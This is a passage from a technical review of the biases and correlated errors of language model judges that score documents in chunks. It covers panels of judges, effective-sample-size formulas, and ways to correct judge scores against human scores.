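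In Popov's second study, the judges scored complete texts, and two of the three did show self-preference. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 90 texts with a neutral filename, written by models from the same three families. Popov predicted each judge's score for its own family's texts from how high the judge scored the other families' texts and how the other judges scored its family's texts. GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points above the prediction, Gemini 0.55 above and Claude 0.28 below.

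These results suggest that judges may favour their own model's style more than its choice of content, but nobody has compared the two on the same material. Popov's method also can't show which judge is right, because it would give the same result if Gemini's texts had a real strength that only Gemini's judge detected.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has the same limit. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer made this preference about 8% smaller, so hiding the models' names would not have prevented it.

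Giving judges an official answer can help reduce self-preference. Lin found no sign that judges favoured their own model family when they marked exam answers against the official ones. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics, so checkable criteria don't fully prevent it.

If a judge favours its own model's prose, the bias would apply to every chunk that the model wrote, so averaging the chunk scores would not remove it from the score of a wholly machine-written report. In a report that is half human and half machine writing, the bias would be about half as large.

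### Machine-written prose in general

Language model judges may favour machine-written text even when another model wrote it. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model judge scored the stories without being told who wrote them. The human and machine stories differ in many ways, so the human readers' scores have to serve as the control for quality.

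The judge scored the machine-written stories higher on all eleven criteria. Human readers' scores differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and also favoured the machine-written stories. The judge scored the machine-written stories 0.70 points higher for novelty, while the readers scored them 0.15 points higher. For creativity, the judge gave every machine-written story a 5, the highest score it used, and gave the human stories an average of 4.90, so its scores on that criterion could not have shown a larger preference.

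*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar pattern for research papers. In pairs of papers on the same topic, AI reviewers scored the machine-written paper higher 66% of the time and the human-written one higher 26% of the time. The comparison alone cannot show how much of that gap is bias, because the machine-written papers may have been better in some respects.

Whether a preference for machine writing counts as an error depends on whose judgement defines the true score, as with the bar exam answers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had writers from creative writing programmes and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from instructions and examples, while lay judges preferred the machine version. After the models trained on those authors' complete works, the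 experts preferred the machine version 62% of the time.

Lay readers' ratings are also a much noisier reference than trained readers' ratings. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among readers with creative writing training and 0.08 among general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This preference and the label effect work in opposite directions, since judges tend to score machine-written stories higher when the stories are unlabelled and lower when a label says a machine wrote them. The two effects might partly cancel in a correctly labelled text, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal. A preference for machine prose would normally affect every machine-written chunk, so averaging would not remove it.

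### First language and dialect

Real essays are a poor test of bias against a writer's first language. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that score differences between language groups in a standard collection of TOEFL essays partly reflect differences in English proficiency. An experiment can instead keep the content the same and change only the language.

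Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short argumentative essays and made three altered versions of each. Two models scored them from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
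| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

These deductions are errors under the stated instructions, provided that the informal versions preserved every argument, though some would be right if the aim were to assess the quality of the English. Scores for answers in mathematics and programming fell little or not at all, perhaps because the models could check whether the answers were correct.

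Subtler differences had much less effect in the larger experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues on research papers. They also rewrote the 504 papers with features typical of native or non-native academic English, keeping both versions grammatical and professional. None of the six reviewers significantly preferred either version. When the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, all three clearly preferred the native versions, so the versions differed enough for the experiment to detect such a bias.

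The two results are compatible. The non-native essays contained misused articles and unusual prepositions, while the non-native papers differed mainly in their range of vocabulary and sentence structures. Most models in the second experiment were also newer. Current judges may show little bias against writers whose English is correct but plain. These studies are less reassuring about writers who make frequent mistakes.

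Dialect is harder to test, because a translation into a dialect may not resemble how people really use it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) points out that most test collections create African American English artificially from standard English, which tends to make the bias look smaller than it is. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. Models rated how strongly each tweet showed traits associated with stereotypes, and they were more biased when they saw both versions together. Although the models did not rate quality, this gives some reason to score texts separately.

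A writer's first language or dialect usually shows in every chunk of a report or essay, so averaging the chunk scores would not remove a penalty for it. In a novel where only one character speaks in dialect, the effect on the average would depend on how many chunks contain that character's speech.

### The order of texts in a comparison

Judges that compare two texts may favour one because it comes first or second. To test for this, researchers show each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges were from choosing each position 50% of the time. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally had smaller gaps.

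A recent model can still have a strong position bias on a particular task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those choices were for the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so only 106 times, choosing the second position in 68 of them. Soumik found almost no position bias in any of the five judges, but the two texts in each pair were identical. A judge can easily call identical texts a tie, so that test may miss a bias that appears when texts differ.

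This problem doesn't arise when a judge scores each chunk separately, because it has no second text to compare. But the prompt usually lists the possible scores in a fixed order, which can cause a similar problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies whether judges favour scores because of their place in that list. It uses a balanced set of orders in which every score appears equally often in each place, which takes ten orders for a five-point scale. Someone scoring a 40-chunk document could spread these orders across the chunks without extra scoring, as with different wordings of the instructions, so that the effect of position largely cancels in the average.

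## Independence across chunks and across judges

A judge that marks down hedged prose will probably underrate every chunk of a cautiously written report. Its errors on those chunks are not independent, because an error on one chunk makes a similar error on the others more likely.

Say five similar chunks all deserve an 8. If the judge gives them 7, 9, 8, 9 and 7, its errors have no common direction. If it gives them 7, 6, 7, 7 and 6, something about the document has probably lowered all five scores.

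In a collection of reports, the scores of chunks from the same report will be correlated even if the judge's errors are independent, because good reports tend to have good chunks. A researcher therefore has to subtract the true scores before checking whether the errors are correlated.

A judge's errors on different chunks can become dependent in several ways. The judge may misjudge one author's style throughout a document. If chunks overlap to avoid cutting a passage in half, one misread passage can affect two scores. A judge that scores chunks in a single conversation can see its earlier scores, and a mistake in a running summary can affect every later chapter. A longer document reduces the error in the average score more when only neighbouring chunks share errors, as with overlap, than when all chunks do, as with style.

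### The effective number of scores

Let the n chunk errors each average zero and have variance σ², and let any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

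n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of scores. It approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

In the earlier example of a 40-chunk report, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the correlation ρ between chunk scores is 0.2, the 40 scores give the same precision as 4.5 independent ones, and the 95% margin is ±1.10 instead of ±0.37. However many chunks the report has, they can't give more precision than 5 independent scores, so the margin can't fall below ±1.05.

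| Correlation | 10 chunks are worth | 40 chunks are worth | 150 chunks are worth | Upper limit | Margin with 40 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 150 | none | ±0.37 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 60.2 | 100 | ±0.44 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 20 | ±0.64 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 | ±1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | ±1.68 |

A correlation of 0.01 between chunks' errors would be very hard to detect, yet with it, averaging 150 chunks reduces error only as much as averaging about 60 independent ones. The margins also assume that the error of the average is roughly normal. The central limit theorem doesn't guarantee this when chunks share part of their error, because averaging doesn't change the distribution of the shared part.

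### Shared error as correlation or as bias

Write the error on chunk i as U + eᵢ, where U is the same for every chunk of a document and the eᵢ are independent. Over a collection of documents, let U average zero with variance τ², and let the eᵢ have variance ω². Two chunks of the same document then have errors with a covariance of τ², so

ρ = τ²/(τ² + ω²).

In the example with ρ = 0.2, U has a standard deviation of 0.54 and the eᵢ have one of 1.07.

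U is a fixed bias for any one document. An example is the judge that adds 0.8 to every chunk of some documents and subtracts 0.8 from every chunk of the others. If U is +0.54 for a document, its average score converges to a value 0.54 too high.

The assumptions of independence and unbiasedness therefore either both hold or both fail. If someone ignored U and reported a margin of ±0.37, that margin would contain the true score for about 49% of the documents in this collection, not 95%.

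We cannot estimate U from one document's scores. Scores of 7, 6, 7, 7 and 6 could come from a document that deserves an 8 and a judge that dislikes its style, or equally well from a document that deserves a 6.6. Scoring many documents does help estimate the collection's average quality. Over 100 unrelated documents, the average of U would typically be about 0.05 from zero, though each document's score would still be off by about half a point.

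### Weaker conditions that are enough

The average score can converge even if the errors are not fully independent. If the errors have equal variances but the correlation differs from pair to pair, the formula still holds with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs. As more scores are averaged, the variance of the average shrinks to zero if ρ does, which happens when only nearby chunks have correlated errors.

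When chunks overlap, the errors in their scores can be correlated. Suppose each of 40 chunks shares a third of its text with the next one, and the judge's errors arise independently in each third. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of 1/3 and all other pairs have none, so the 40 scores are worth about 24 independent ones. The same text could be covered by 27 chunks without overlap, so the extra scores add no precision. Overlap may still be worthwhile if it prevents the judge from misreading passages at the boundaries.

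The correlation between chunk scores can also fall gradually with distance. If it is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between chunks two apart, and keeps halving, 40 chunks are equivalent to about 14 independent scores and 400 chunks to about 134. If the correlation were 0.5 between all pairs, even 400 chunks would be equivalent to only about 2 independent scores.

A different condition applies to a judge that scores chunks in order and can see what came before. Its error on each chunk must have an expected value of zero given everything before it, including the judge's own earlier errors. The size of the errors can depend on the past, so they may be larger after a confusing chapter, as long as their expected value is still zero.

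Under this condition, Hoeffding's bound holds unchanged. This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. The original proof used independence to split the expected value of a product into separate factors. The new proof starts with the last chunk. Given the past, the expected value of its factor is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8), by the same lemma as before. That leaves a product over the first n − 1 chunks, and repeating the step bounds the remaining factors one at a time.

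### What earlier verdicts do to later ones

Experiments suggest that a judge's verdicts are often not independent of one another. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about program code, forum comments and meals. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had the same answer. These one-sided histories moved the next verdict towards the common answer by about five percentage points on average. The shift was roughly twice as large for items on which the model was already unsure, and histories of mostly "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of histories of mostly "yes" answers. About 7% of the replies were unreadable, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the effect almost disappears.

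Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference. If chunk scores behave the same way, a run of low scores at the start of a document would lower all the later ones. That correlation would not fade with distance, so averaging over a longer document would not remove it.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in numerical scores. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts, including creative writing and summaries, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while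 Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

For GPT-4.1 in particular, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the judge to disregard the information. The instruction did not reduce the effect on numerical scores, which they tested with one model and one task, but it improved accuracy in a separate experiment where judges sorted company data into categories. The scoring experiment had no high earlier scores, so it didn't test whether a 5 would raise later ratings. The earlier score also belonged to a previous version of the same text, so a neighbouring chapter's score might have less influence.

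The closest test to scoring a document in one conversation is *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. It graded each report separately, then all of them in one conversation in alphabetical order of filename, and then all of them in one conversation in reverse order, with three runs of each. Grades from both orders differed significantly from the separate grades.

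The order also affected the ranking of the students. On a measure where 1 is perfect consistency, the rankings from the two orders agreed at 0.53, while separate gradings of a larger set of reports agreed at 0.67 or better. Of the 12 reports that human markers had graded low, separate grading put the most in the bottom fifth, but the counts were 5, 4 and 3, so the difference could easily be chance. These were whole reports by different students, and nobody appears to have run the same test on consecutive chunks of one document.

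### Several texts in one prompt

Putting many texts into one prompt saves money because the instructions appear only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how this affects individual verdicts by having five small open models judge 2,000 items for each of three tasks, 25 to a prompt. Shuffling the items into new groups changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on short student answers and harmful comments. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed 4% to 8%. Larger open models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On the easier task of predicting a review's star rating, the small models changed only 3% to 4%.

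In one case, a model marked a correct student answer as correct when it saw the answer alone, but as partly correct when it saw the answer in two of three groups of texts, nearly always with high confidence. Both the other texts and the model's earlier verdicts contributed to the difference. In a separate test, Xie and Alanwar changed 7% to 23% of decisions by replacing only the earlier verdicts, and 9% to 26% by replacing only the neighbouring texts.

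These percentages overstate the problem for averaged scores, because a small change in a score can move a borderline item across a pass mark. Xie and Alanwar calculate that a context that accounts for 1% of the variance in the underlying scores can change 4.5% of decisions. But grouping also shifts verdicts systematically. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random groups differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases, so averaging over many groupings doesn't recover the verdict an item gets when judged alone.

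Position in the group also matters. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), models scored how relevant passages were to a search query. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave passages far lower scores in a group than one at a time, except at the very front of the group. GPT-4o's scores hardly differed. If a judge like Sonnet scored a novel in groups of ten chapters, chapters 1, 11 and 21 could look better than they are.

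Scoring each chunk in a separate call prevents all these effects. Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items and note that storing the processed instructions for reuse saves most of the extra cost. Separate calls also help when a judge scores several criteria. In Sunkavalli's essay study, scores for different criteria from a single call reflected a common impression of the essay, and asking about each criterion separately halved this effect.

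### How strongly chunk errors correlate

Scoring chunks in separate calls does not remove errors that come from the document itself, such as misjudging its style. No published study appears to have measured the resulting correlation between chunk errors, ρ. To estimate it, a researcher would need human marks for individual chunks from many documents. After subtracting these marks from the judge's scores, the researcher could estimate ρ as the share of the remaining variance that lies between documents. Different people should mark the chunks of each document, because a single harsh marker would make the judge look too generous on all of them.

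Repeated judgements of a single item offer a rough comparison. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 after controlling for whether the answer was right. Ten judgements therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Most of the error came from how a model read the particular item, and little from random sampling.

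Chunks of a document differ from each other much more than ten readings of the same text do, so their errors should be less correlated. But even a correlation of 0.05 limits a document of any length to 20 effective scores, as the table of effective numbers shows.

Errors can also cluster around particular criteria. In Zhu's checklist test, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, whereas an even spread would have put about 3 there. If the judge misinterprets a line in a rubric and scores every chunk with that rubric, the errors will recur throughout the document.

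### The case for panels

Adding a second model might help where adding more chunks does not, because another model may not share the first one's bias against a style. *RoPoLL* traces the use of panels of models as judges to Verga and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 to average the scores of several smaller, cheaper models from different families. In their experiments, the panel matched or outperformed a single large judge. *RoPoLL* adds that averaging is the best way to combine judges when their errors centre on the true score and extreme errors are rare.

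The formula for chunks also applies to judges. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. A panel therefore adds more when its members make different mistakes.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured independence across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

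Kohli recorded a 1 for each pair that a model got wrong and a 0 for each that it got right, then computed the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of models. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but this explained only a small part of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

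Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Changing the prompt or the temperature had almost no effect, while asking the models to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46. On two other collections of sentence pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, and the best single model beat the panel on both. Kohli notes that this doesn't contradict Verga and colleagues, who compared panels with the average judge. A panel can still be a sensible choice when there are no correct answers to show which judge is best.

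Human annotators share mistakes too, though apparently fewer than language models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the collection. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

Classifying sentence pairs is very different from scoring prose, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to essays or novels. But the evidence on writing is no more encouraging: Corsi and colleagues found error correlations of about 0.92 on psychology assignments, which makes three judges equivalent to 1.06 independent ones, although some of that correlation came from the human marks.

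*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared newer judges on nine collections with human labels, including a set of essays by English learners. The judges were three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two classifiers that choose among permitted answers without generating text. In the comparison that included the classifier Jev, the average kappa on the learner essays was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. Across the collections, when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

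Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noise in the human labels, or severity shared by all the judges, could explain why the judges agree more with each other than with people. But shared severity is itself a shared error, and adding more judges would not remove it.

### Independence and accuracy

A panel with more independent errors is not necessarily more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. The ten judges on their main panel were five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

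GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a much higher correlation of 0.56 on 400 of these pairs, which made the three of them worth only 1.41 independent judges. But they were right 91% to 93% of the time, compared with an average of 63% for the ten weaker judges. This makes the three strong judges preferable to the ten weaker ones, even though their mistakes overlap more. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

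Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and a panel of six strong and five weak judges was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second collection, where the strong models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the strong judges.

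More sophisticated ways of combining votes have had limited success. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and, separately, using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges. *RoPoLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. One wildly wrong judge out of three can't move it far, but it offers no protection when most judges make the same error.

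In principle, the correlations between judges' votes can contain information about the right answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case in which each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the right answer is, but the judges tend to vote alike, in either direction, when the right answer is yes. A rule that treats the votes as independent gets no information from them, however many judges there are, while one that measures how strongly the judges agree is almost always right once the panel is large. The paper also reports better results than standard voting rules on three real datasets, but the method is for yes-or-no verdicts and depends on modelling the correlations correctly.

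### Which part of the error a panel removes

Judges differ in severity, and a panel can reduce the error this causes. Sunkavalli found that two models agreed equally well with the human ranking of essays, but their scores for the same essay differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

*CyclicJudge* separates such differences from random error. Five models answered 80 two-part questions several times and also judged all the answers from 1 to 10. The analysis divides the variance of a model's average score into parts due to the choice of questions, the variation between its answers, the severity of the judges and a remainder. Severity here means a judge's average distance from the mean of all five. If K judges out of a panel of M score every answer, and the severities have variance S², the part due to severity is

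(S²/K) × (M − K)/(M − 1).

Asking more questions reduces the other parts but not the part due to the choice of judges. For answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, S² was 0.43, so the choice of a single judge typically moved the average by 0.65 points. With two judges the average would typically move by 0.40 points, and with all five it would not move, because their average is the reference.

Five judges can score a set of answers with no more calls than one judge if they take turns. Each judge then scores a fifth of the answers, and their differences in severity still cancel. With five calls per question, a single judge's top-ranked model differed from the panel's 51% of the time. Taking turns reduced this to 20%. Having all five judges score the same answer reduced it to 27%, because that left fewer different answers to average.

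The same approach suits a document in chunks. Divide the error variance of a chunk score into four parts: C for an error that all judges make throughout the document, J for one that a particular judge makes throughout it, H for one that all judges make on a particular chunk, and R for the rest. If k judges contribute equally to s scores spread evenly over n chunks, the variance of the average is

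C + J/k + H/n + R/s.

The table uses invented values of C = 0.15, J = 0.14, H = 0.45 and R = 0.70. They add up to 1.44, the square of 1.2. With these values, a single judge's errors on different chunks have a correlation of about 0.2.

| Who scores the 40 chunks | Calls | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores all of them | 40 | 0.56 |
| Five judges score eight each | 40 | 0.45 |
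| Five judges each score all of them | 200 | 0.44 |
| Limit with unlimited judges and chunks | – | 0.39 |

Sharing the chunks among five judges reduces error nearly as much as collecting five complete sets of scores, with a fifth of the calls. The chunks should go to the judges at random, so that the most lenient judge doesn't get all the opening chapters. The remaining 0.39 comes from C, the error that every judge makes throughout the document. If all the judges also score every document one point too high, their error correlations will not show it.

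## Measuring and correcting bias with human scores

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 reports an average score of 7.4. The reports may deserve that average, or they may deserve 6.8 and the judge may be 0.6 points too generous. The scores would be the same in both cases. In X = T + b + e, adding any constant to every true score T and subtracting it from the bias b leaves every X unchanged, so more scores from the same judge cannot show which case is true. A second judge's scores can show that the two judges differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

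Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. If a judge passes 60% of a collection, it may be that 60% of the texts are good and the judge is right every time. But it would also pass 60% if half the texts were good and it passed 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, or if 75% were good and it passed 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

Measuring a language model's bias as a judge requires comparing its scores with scores from another source, usually people. The corrections in this section treat those reference scores as correct, so any bias in the human scores remains.

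### What judge scores reveal about rankings

According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a judge's pass-or-fail scores can put several writers in the right order if the judge does better than guessing and has the same error rates for every writer. A writer with more good texts then gets more passes, even though nobody knows how many passes are correct. If judges may treat their own writing differently, two judges and four writers are enough to recover the order.

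On a scale with three or more levels, equal error rates are no longer enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 texts by each of two writers from 1 to 3:

| | 1s | 2s | 3s | Average if the judge is always right | Average if it gives half the texts that deserve a 2 a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Writer B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In the last column, the judge makes only that one kind of mistake, at the same rate for both writers. Writer A's 40 scores of 2 then imply 80 texts that deserve a 2, and writer B's 10 imply 20. The scores fit both columns equally well, but the better writer is different in each.

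Vossler and colleagues prove the general result with geometry. On a three-level scale, the shares of 1s, 2s and 3s that a writer receives can be plotted as a point in a triangle, or two-dimensional simplex. Three more points show how the judge scores texts that deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3. Without human scores, the positions of these three points are unknown, and different positions can reverse the writers' ranking.

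Many rankings change little despite uncertainty about the judge's error rates, because the writers differ widely in ability. Vossler and colleagues first assumed that a judge's error rates were equal for all writers, then relaxed that assumption and recalculated the rankings. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at above 0.95 on a collection of news summaries and at 0.86 on a set of mathematics problems, where many writers had similar ability. On the mathematics problems, their 95% intervals for each writer's rank, which allow for uncertainty about the judge, contained the true rank 74% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary intervals. The method's results are only as reliable as its prior assumptions about how good judges usually are.

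### Correcting pass-or-fail verdicts

If people have checked some of a judge's verdicts, its error rates can be used to correct the share of texts it passes. Let θ be the share that deserve to pass. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge passes a text that deserves to pass, and q₀ the probability that it fails a text that deserves to fail. The judge's passes consist of correct passes and mistaken ones, so the share it passes is

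p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, this is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. As a check, if 50 of 100 texts are good, the judge passes 45 of the good texts and 15 of the bad ones. That is 60 passes in total, which matches p = 0.6.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges and calculate the margin of error of its result. They show that this judge's bias depends on the share of good texts in the collection. It passes too many texts if fewer than 75% are good, and too few if more than 75% are.

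The correction can be expensive in precision, because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 enlarges every random error. Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 1,000 texts, and people supply the correct verdicts for another 100 good texts and 100 bad ones to estimate its error rates. The standard error of the corrected share is

√((0.6 × 0.4/1000 + 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1/100)/0.6²) ≈ 0.052.

If people had instead judged 200 texts chosen at random from the collection, the share they passed would have had a standard error of 0.035, so using the judge's 1,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise.

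A result proved by Lee and colleagues implies that a judge with equal error rates on good and bad texts must be right at least 85.4% of the time before this correction can beat human verdicts alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The requirement is higher if the collection isn't evenly split between good and bad texts. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier collection.

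### Correcting numeric scores

*Prediction-powered inference* is a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for predictions of any kind. For a judge's scores it has four steps:

1. The judge scores a large collection, and someone averages the scores.
2. People and the judge both score a random sample of other texts from the same source.
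3. For each text in this calibration sample, someone subtracts the judge's score from the human score, then averages the gaps.
4. The corrected average is the judge's average plus the mean gap.

If the judge's average for 1,000 texts is 7.4 and the mean gap (human score minus judge score) on 50 double-scored texts is −0.6, the corrected average is 6.8. In expectation, the judge's average equals the true average plus the bias, and the mean gap equals minus the bias, so adding the two cancels the bias. The correction works even if the judge is lenient, compresses the scale or favours certain styles, because it requires only that the calibration sample be random.

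Its precision depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge's scores have one of 1.2, and the gaps have one of 0.9, which implies a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the corrected average is

√(1.2²/1000 + 0.9²/50) ≈ 0.13.

The standard error of the average of the 50 human scores alone is 1.5/√50 ≈ 0.21. Nearly all of the corrected average's error comes from the 50 texts that people scored, so having the judge score another 10,000 texts would hardly help.

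With a weaker judge, the gaps vary more and the correction can be less precise than the human scores alone. A weight λ solves this problem:

corrected average = human average on the 50 + λ × (judge's average on the 1,000 − judge's average on the 50).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores and by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of texts that both humans and the judge score and N is the number that only the judge scores. Estimating λ from the calibration sample, as people do in practice, can bias the result slightly if the sample is small.

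The table keeps the standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2 and varies the correlation between human and judge scores.

| Correlation | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Human scores needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 55 |
| 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 219 |

Corsi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.47 between a language model's scores and human marks on psychology assignments. Combining the scores of a judge like that with 50 human marks would give an estimate about as precise as 63 human marks alone.

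### Correcting the score of one document

The correction of −0.6 applies to the average of the collection. It can also be added to each text's score, but those scores will still typically be off by 0.9, the standard deviation of the gaps. If the judge scores one report too low because of its style, having people mark more of the other reports will not fix that score.

Correcting a single document's score requires people to score a random sample of its own chunks. The corrected score is the judge's average over all the chunks plus the average difference, human score minus judge's score, on the sampled chunks. If the judge scores every chunk half a point too low because of the document's style, the correction adds that half point back.

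In the earlier example of a 40-chunk report, the error that all the chunks share has a standard deviation of 0.54, and the rest of each chunk's error has a standard deviation of 1.07. If the human scores are correct, the typical error of the document's average is as follows.

| Chunks that people score | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
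| 20 | 0.17 |

Three human scores make the result slightly worse, because three gaps are too few to distinguish the shared error from chance. Ten human scores halve the typical error. Using the ten human scores without the judge would give a larger typical error, 0.42 if the chunks' true scores had a standard deviation of 1.5.

People have to score a random sample of the chunks. If they score only the opening chapters, the correction will be right for the opening and may be wrong for the rest. Even with a random sample, the result is still an average of chunk scores, so it misses an impossible plot if every chapter reads well alone. In a collection of documents, human marks for whole documents can partly correct this. The mean gap between those marks and the judge's chunk averages includes the average effect of faults that no chunk shows, but it can't be used to identify which documents have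 them.

To correct the average score of a collection, the calibration sample should contain chunks from many documents rather than many chunks from a few. If the errors on chunks of the same document have a correlation of 0.2, ten chunks from each of five documents give only about as much information about the average error as 18 chunks from different documents.

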